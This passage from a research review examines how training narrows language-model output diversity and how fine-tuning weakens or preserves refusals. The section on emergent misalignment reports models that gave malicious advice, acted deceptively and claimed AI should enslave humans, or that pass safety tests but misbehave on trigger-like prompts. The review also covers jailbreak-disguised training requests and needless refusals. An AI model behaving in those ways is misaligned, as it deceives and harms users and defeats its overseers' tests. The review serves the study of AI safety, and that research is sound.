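Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to avoid fine-tuning on answers from only one or two teachers. That is plausible, but the study shows only that narrower data and a larger early loss of diversity occurred together. The fine-tuning sets for Think and Instruct differ in several other ways. For instance, Instruct's set leaves out the reasoning and includes examples of calling software functions. The study also compares only one model of each kind, so it can't show how much the result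 would vary if the developers repeated the training.

The models also differ in starting point, because Instruct's developers fine-tuned it from the Think model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's 38% loss in the table therefore reflects two rounds of fine-tuning, the second of which restored some diversity. The broader data may have caused that recovery, but further training on almost any different data might have done the same. A cleaner test would start both models from the base model, use the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers.

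Whatever caused the early difference, it didn't last. Instruct lost much more than Think during preference optimization and finished with slightly less diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers more alike. They report that its diversity did not recover when they forced it to answer without reasoning. Their detailed results support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the added variety probably came from errors.

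### When less variety is the purpose

Much of the variety a base model loses in training is unwanted, such as wrong arithmetic, broken programs and replies that ignore the question. Someone who asks for 17 × 24, for example, wants 408 every time. On this view, a fall in diversity is often a sign that training worked.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this by measuring diversity twice, once over all answers and once over correct answers only. If training had only removed wrong answers, the correct ones would be as varied as before. The table gives the results of this method for the finished Instruct model on four tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about format, and MBPP consists of short programming problems. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

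| Test | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower shares (83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP) than its detailed results, which imply 91% to 95% for IFEval and 62% to 65% for MBPP, depending on the model. With either set of figures, the defense is strong for HumanEval and weak for IFEval, where correct replies can vary widely and training removed much of that variety.

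The HumanEval figure is less certain than it looks because the base model solved only 14% of the problems within 16 attempts, while Instruct solved nearly all of them. The base model's diversity among correct answers was therefore measured on a small and probably easy set of problems.

Even a real narrowing among correct answers may do little harm. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points, to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Think still scored 93.4%, so most users would prefer it.

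On HumanEval, however, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt per problem (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). A developer who selected by single-attempt score would have kept Think, which solves fewer problems when retries are allowed, but the gap at 16 attempts is only about four problems.

The defense is weakest for creative writing and contested questions. A language model judge rated both finished models' stories above the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A person who asks for a story gets a better one, but it is much like the stories other people get for the same request. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize this similarity, and most benchmarks can't either because they score each answer on its own.

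On PRISM, a set of questions about values, Think kept 22% of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance. This measure can't be used to tell whether particular opinions disappeared. In a separate test, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, which could mean that the model expresses several views or that it is inconsistent.

### Similar answers from different companies

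Users could make up for one model's narrowness by consulting several, if models from different companies gave different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered every request 50 times.

On a scale where identical texts score 1, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, averaged 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to describe the same phone case.

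For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also paired answers to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 is to be expected, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of the paper that the reference is not a matched baseline.

For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the range between companies may therefore reflect little more than a shared prompt. A shared prompt does not explain all of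 the effect, however, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors for time seemed to form just two clusters, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but the rest used many different images, so the metaphors were more varied than two clusters would suggest. Time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried.

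It is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither team had a usable set of them. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but suspected that language models had written most of it. People might also favor the river, which is a very old metaphor for time.

A model's default answers can be less varied than what it is able to produce. Prompts that asked for unusual imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers the team could classify, but they did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

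### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes matter more than shared slogans because they defeat the purpose of asking a second model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, the most common wrong answer would have drawn about 23% of the models. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

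*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, particularly when both are accurate overall. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure means little by itself, because 15 models guessing at random would reach 98.7% on four-option questions.

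Similar training is only one possible explanation for shared errors. A well-written wrong option can mislead both people and models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will also appear to make the same error, which may partly explain why accurate models agree more.

### Whether reinforcement learning shrinks the set of solvable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards selects a model's own answers by a single score, correctness. Its effect on variety is therefore relevant to the first step of the argument, although it selects answers rather than training data. The dispute is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

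Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning to their base models on math, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of math and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to find some others. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new solutions.

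The first major objection was that base models reach some right answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. But luck can't explain all of the base models' right answers. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24. They also saw the reversal in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

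In another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the decline but dispute its meaning. They followed individual problems during training and found that some problems the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable. More problems went the other way, so the gains didn't show in the total. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256 but can still narrow the model's answers.

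Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A developer who chose between these two versions by pass@1 would have taken the later one. Training only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, so the decline isn't inevitable.

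Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the reported reversals were statistically sound. Among nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly met the standard, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. The length limits also distorted the comparison. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of its trained version's. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model, at a point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

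Where the loss was real, it came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most hard problems became easier, so training had not made the model uniformly narrower. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* also reports the loss on problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, so the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples the right one.

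Yang also ran a controlled experiment, training all the models from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model. All four reinforcement learning runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. This is the clearest evidence so far that the training itself can cause the reversal.

A mathematical argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) suggests that some loss is unavoidable. Liu describes training with the same exponential reweighting rule that governs selection among types of instruction, but applies it to ways of solving problems. Liu proves that if every approach is the only one that works for some problems, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

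Suppose one approach solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and a model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.5. If training raises the first approach's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.66, but the chance of solving a problem that needs the second approach falls from 50% to 10% per attempt. Pass@2 is 0.75 both before and after training, and pass@3 falls from 0.88 to 0.78.

The proof assumes that no approach does at least as well as the others on every problem, since concentrating on such an approach would do no harm. Liu's model also fixes the list of approaches and what each can solve, so it cannot account for training that improves an approach or creates a new one.

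*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities appear when a model becomes more reliable at the individual steps of a task. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training depends on the base model's initial ability. Training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it already does well, but may also let it solve tasks at the edge of its ability.

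The narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported therefore occurs, but less often than their curves suggested, and training choices affect it. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the far larger training runs behind the strongest current models.

### What developers don't disclose

Jiang and colleagues could not explain why models from different companies give similar answers, because the companies keep their training details private. They suggest that the companies may share data sources or that synthetic text may have contaminated the training data. Companies that tune their data to the same benchmarks might also converge, but to check this, outsiders would need to know which datasets each company tried and rejected, and why.

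Even for Olmo 3, whose training data is public, Karouzos and colleagues studied the data the developers used, not how they chose it. The developers may have chosen the two-teacher data because it scored better on a benchmark than broader data, or they may never have tried an alternative. The finished models would look the same in both cases.

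## Fine-tuning experiments that test safety

Several teams have fine-tuned language models and then tested whether they still behaved safely. In most of these tests, safe behavior means refusing a harmful request or answering it without giving harmful help. The experiments are relevant to the last part of the argument, that narrowing makes a model less safe. Training on a narrow skill could weaken a model's existing safe behavior, and safety training that covers too few kinds of request might not carry over to others. A model whose answers vary less could also be less safe for that reason alone.

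### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the loss of refusals widely known. The researchers fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, for one pass on harmless, general-purpose instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect. Requests involving fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

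Alpaca and Dolly cover many topics and tasks, so narrow data can't be the main cause of this damage. Qi and colleagues used versions without safety-related questions, and that omission probably contributed to it. Adding 250 examples of safe responses to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Evol-Instruct's "sorry" rule, which probably removes refusals, could make the problem worse.

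Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effect of new data from the effect of training itself. They fine-tuned a model of about 1 billion parameters on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself, using the same number of passes. They repeated each run with five random seeds. Training on the original answers made the model fulfill many more of 440 harmful requests. Training on its own answers increased that number far less, and one pass through its own answers to Dolly even made it slightly safer.

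The number of training steps therefore explains little of the damage. A lack of variety in the data doesn't explain it well either, because answers from one small model are probably less varied than the original ones, though Fraser and colleagues didn't measure this. They conclude that safety suffers because the content is new to the model. Synthetic data usually comes from a different, stronger model, so it would be new in this sense.

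Their results also show that a single run can give an uncertain estimate. With the same data and settings, a model trained with one random seed fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests, and a model trained with another seed fulfilled 82%.

### Training on benchmark questions

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used data much closer to what a benchmark-guided search would favor. They fine-tuned four models on the training questions from GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a text), and on Science10k, a set of harder science questions with written reasoning. For each model and dataset, they tried four training settings, saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, and picked the most accurate of the 20 copies. This selects by benchmark score, but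 among training settings rather than datasets.

The table shows the percentage of 1,840 harmful requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
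| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two largest increases, both for Qwen models trained on ARC, are mostly an artifact. ARC's answers are single letters, and models trained on them often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a severe narrowing, but the test counted it as a loss of safety.

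GSM8K and Science10k are a better guide because their answers contain full sentences. Training on them raised the share of harmful responses by less than two percentage points in four cases and lowered it in the other four. Qwen3-4B, the least safe model before training, improved the most. On this evidence, training on narrow benchmark data often does not weaken refusals, and any weakening is small.

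*RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports substantial safety losses after training on GSM8K, including for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, though the losses were smaller than after training on harmful data. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K made it safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

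Studies also disagree about whether safety recovers with longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally fell during the first two passes over the data and then recovered, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery. But Fraser and colleagues counted every request that a model fulfilled, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B during training on Alpaca, the share of fulfilled requests rose while the share of harmful answers fell.

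### Choosing between equally good models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method that tries to preserve safety during fine-tuning. It compares a model's parameters before and after its original instruction and safety training to find the direction in which that training moved them. Where a later fine-tuning update points too far from this direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the update that lies along it.

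The table compares the most accurate GSM8K model from each method.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | SafeLoRA accuracy (%) | Ordinary harmful answers (%) | SafeLoRA harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

For Llama, a developer selecting by math score would choose ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting model solved about nine more of the 1,319 test problems but gave harmful answers to about 69 more of the 1,840 harmful requests. For Qwen, the same rule would select the safer model. This is underspecification applied to safety, because selecting by math score can make safety, which the score does not measure, either worse or better.

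A safety test run alongside the math benchmark would reveal the difference for Llama. The developer would still have to decide how much math accuracy to give up for a safer model.

### Similar examples and safety training that lasts

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested more directly whether narrow data harms safety. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations to sort the Alpaca examples into 20 clusters, then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples from one cluster. This damaged the model's safety about 16% more than fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. A similar experiment with Dolly gave nearly the same result.

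This suggests that a small, uniform dataset can be particularly damaging. But the cluster's questions also shared a format, which may itself cause damage, and the comparison set was fairly uniform too. A set of 100 examples drawn evenly from all 20 clusters would have been a better control.

Their main experiment varied the safety data instead. They started with Llama 2 models that had no safety training and taught them to follow instructions, mixing in harmful prompts with safe responses. The full safety set had 7,774 prompts. Other versions used only the 5,000 most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. The team then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat messages with summaries.

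The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer after this last step.

| Model and later data | No safety data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 55.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 55.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 49.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 85.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

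Models whose safety training used the prompts least similar to the later task were 3 to 10 points safer than those trained on the most similar prompts. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on data resembling the later task covers too narrow a range and is easier to overwrite. But they measured how similar the two datasets were, not how varied either one was, so the 5,000 least similar prompts might be just as narrow as the 5,000 most similar.

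The full set did better than any subset in all four rows. It consists of the 5,000 prompts least similar to the later data plus the 2,774 most similar, so adding those 2,774 improved results by 6 to 17 points. The improvement could come from more data, broader coverage, or both. Whatever the reason, a developer would do better to keep the similar prompts than to discard them.

A safety test before the last step would have missed most of this. The versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the three subsets each initially gave unsafe answers to about 7% of the requests. A developer who expects to fine-tune a model further, or to let customers do so, has to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

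### Safety data that fills its own gaps

Data Advisor, an early method for making safety data more varied, uses a language model to keep a running summary of the safety issues that a growing dataset covers. The model identifies an issue that is missing or rare, and the next prompts address it. For example, if the data covers violence and self-harm but not cyberbullying, the next prompt might be about spreading rumors online.

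*Data Advisor* (2024) compares its method with Self-Instruct, which writes new prompts by imitating a few existing ones. Each method produced 10,000 safety prompts, and the same model wrote the safe responses for both. The team mixed each set with 9,000 general instructions and trained three 7-billion-parameter base models on each mixture.

Data Advisor's prompts were more varied in wording than Self-Instruct's, with about 92% of their eight-word sequences distinct, compared with less than 42%. Models trained on Data Advisor's data gave safe answers more often on two outside tests, by 10.1 and 4.6 points on average, and scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU. They were also about as safe or safer in every category of harm. Deliberate variety worked better here than in SPARQ, where varied generation brought no advantage on the out-of-distribution math test.

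The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied topics from the effect of more varied wording, because Data Advisor increased both. It may also have improved the prompts in other ways, since naming a specific issue makes a vague prompt less likely.

### TRIDENT: varying wording, intent and tactic

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of variety separately in *TRIDENT*. Their data pairs harmful requests with safe responses. The requests vary in wording, in the harm the user intends, and in the tactic the user chooses to disguise the request's purpose.

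The team sorted the requests by intent into 100 categories and measured how evenly they were spread. The reported entropies are equivalent to about 74 equally common categories for TRIDENT and 34 to 47 for six earlier datasets. A few kinds of crime dominated some of the earlier datasets.

The team cut every dataset to 3,000 examples and used each to fine-tune a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no safety training. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst harm rating, for TRIDENT and two of the strongest earlier datasets. It leaves out two tests that the team built from the training datasets.

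| Test | No safety training | AART | WildBreak | TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| StrongReject | 25 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| SC-Safety (in Chinese) | 35 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| XSTest, with added disguises | 41 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| AdvBench, with added disguises | 44 | 15 | 14 | 9 |

TRIDENT had the lowest average, but most of its lead comes from the last two rows. The team rewrote the requests in those rows with tactics that also appear in TRIDENT's training data, so they are closer to in-distribution tests. On the three tests that the team left unchanged, TRIDENT's average was only one percentage point lower than WildBreak's (6.3% vs. 7.3%). The table is therefore good evidence that safety training works, but much weaker evidence that TRIDENT's added variety helps on unfamiliar requests.

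TRIDENT may also have succeeded partly because its requests were difficult. The team kept a disguised request only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards, then trained the same model on those requests. TRIDENT also beat WildBreak in five of six comparisons with Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, by 2 to 40 points. But requests that get past one model's safeguards may well be hard for other models too, so this doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause.

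### Testing one kind of variety at a time

Wu and colleagues' smaller experiments are more informative about variety because each changes mainly one thing. To test the effect of varied wording, they compared 3,000 ordinary examples with two less varied sets of the same size. A language model rewrote one set in simpler vocabulary, and the other contained similarly worded examples. Averaged over seven tests, about 12% of answers were extremely harmful after training on the ordinary examples and 19% after training on either of the other sets. The similarly worded examples probably also share topics, but the simplified set was supposed to keep the original intents.

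For intent, they trained one model on requests involving violent and non-violent crime and another on all 14 broad categories of harm. The narrowly trained model was somewhat safer on the two kinds of crime but less safe on the other categories. A developer who tested only those two would have chosen the narrow data. Zhang and colleagues' string-rewriting models showed a similar pattern.

Varying the tactics had the largest effect. Models trained on a single family of tactics gave extremely harmful answers in 20% or 24% of cases, depending on the family, compared with 10% for the model trained on the varied set. The advantage was smaller on two outside collections of disguised requests that the team hadn't rewritten, where the single-family models gave such answers in 24% to 30% of cases and the varied one in about 20%. On one test, training on a single family was slightly worse than no safety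 training (49% against 44%).

### Needless refusals

A model can do well on all these tests by refusing everything. Safety generalization should therefore include answering harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest contains 250 such harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the harmful ones, and Wu and colleagues didn't test for needless refusals either.

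Wu and colleagues found that their model became more helpful on ordinary requests after safety training. But the starting model often gave irrelevant answers or repeated the question, so almost any training on sensible responses might have helped. The result also doesn't show whether the model became too cautious about requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

In *Data Advisor*, a model trained on the safety data without the general instructions answered the harmful requests safely more than 99% of the time, but its MMLU score fell below the base model's. Selecting by safety score alone would have favored this model over the one trained on both kinds of data.

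Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that searched for ways to train models to avoid failures such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that the agents raised scores on safety benchmarks while preserving measured capabilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in an audit with longer conversations. Selection by safety scores can therefore improve safety beyond the tests used for selection. Anthropic cautions that the training may have harmed unmeasured capabilities, and that it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

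### When less variety is safer

Developers want a model to refuse a seriously harmful request every time, so they use safety training to reduce the variety of its answers to such requests. By the pass@k formula, if a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

When a model nearly always gives the same answer, safety depends on which answer it gives, and measures of diversity don't capture that. A model that always refuses a request and a model that always complies could both have a Vendi Score close to 1.

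A safe model still has to respond differently to different prompts, such as a question about killing a computer program and one about killing a person. It may also need several kinds of safe response, such as refusing, explaining the risk or pointing the user to help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fulfilled harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers, which suggests that some of the answers were safe without being refusals. Training that reduces a model's responses to one fixed refusal could remove those better responses, and the model would still score well on a test that counts only refusals.

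Fraser and colleagues came closest to testing whether answer variety itself affects safety when they compared a sampling temperature of 0, which removes the randomness, with 0.7. The fine-tuned Llama models were less safe on average at the higher temperature, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Training that narrows a model could have a different effect, because it changes which answers are likely, whereas raising the temperature only makes the less likely answers appear more often.

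Qi and colleagues provide some evidence that a fine-tuned model can lose its refusals and still do well on ordinary tasks. They also report that their models did not suffer from mode collapse, in which a model repeats a narrow set of outputs. However, their evidence mostly concerns the quality of the answers, so it doesn't rule out a smaller loss of variety.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

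The harm depended on what the examples taught, and not on narrowness alone. In later experiments, equally narrow sets of good code and good advice did not make models unsafe.

The models' behavior also did not become obviously narrower. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes similar results with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky advice on extreme sports. For the extreme-sports model, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport. The misbehavior had spread to many subjects, so a measure of topic variety might not have detected it.

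Lost refusals can't fully explain the effect either. In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, reported that the effect occurs even in base models, which haven't yet had safety training. It was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes more recent explanations. Researchers have found internal features resembling a misaligned persona, and changing their activity changes how much the model misbehaves. Models trained on different harmful datasets also develop a similar internal representation of misalignment. One proposed reason is that a general tendency to misbehave is more stable and fits the training data more easily than a rule such as "write insecure code but otherwise behave well".

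If this is correct, screening for harmful examples matters more than making a dataset varied. Variety could still matter, because a varied dataset might include examples of good behavior that make the narrow rule easier to learn. But mixing in good examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. According to *Conditional misalignment*, models trained on such mixtures can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

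Measurement problems may also exaggerate the effect of narrow data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that was trained on fiction and answered serious questions in the style of a story. An automated judge marked these answers as misaligned. Llama Guard similarly marked the single-letter replies as unsafe. In both cases, the model reproduced a style or format from its training data, and the judge misclassified it as harmful intent or content. Studies that don't check for such errors will tend to find that narrow data makes models less safe, even when it has only changed the style or format of their answers.

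*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples to a dataset can strengthen the harmful effect of examples already in it. Developers therefore have to test the trained model even if they have screened the data and added variety.
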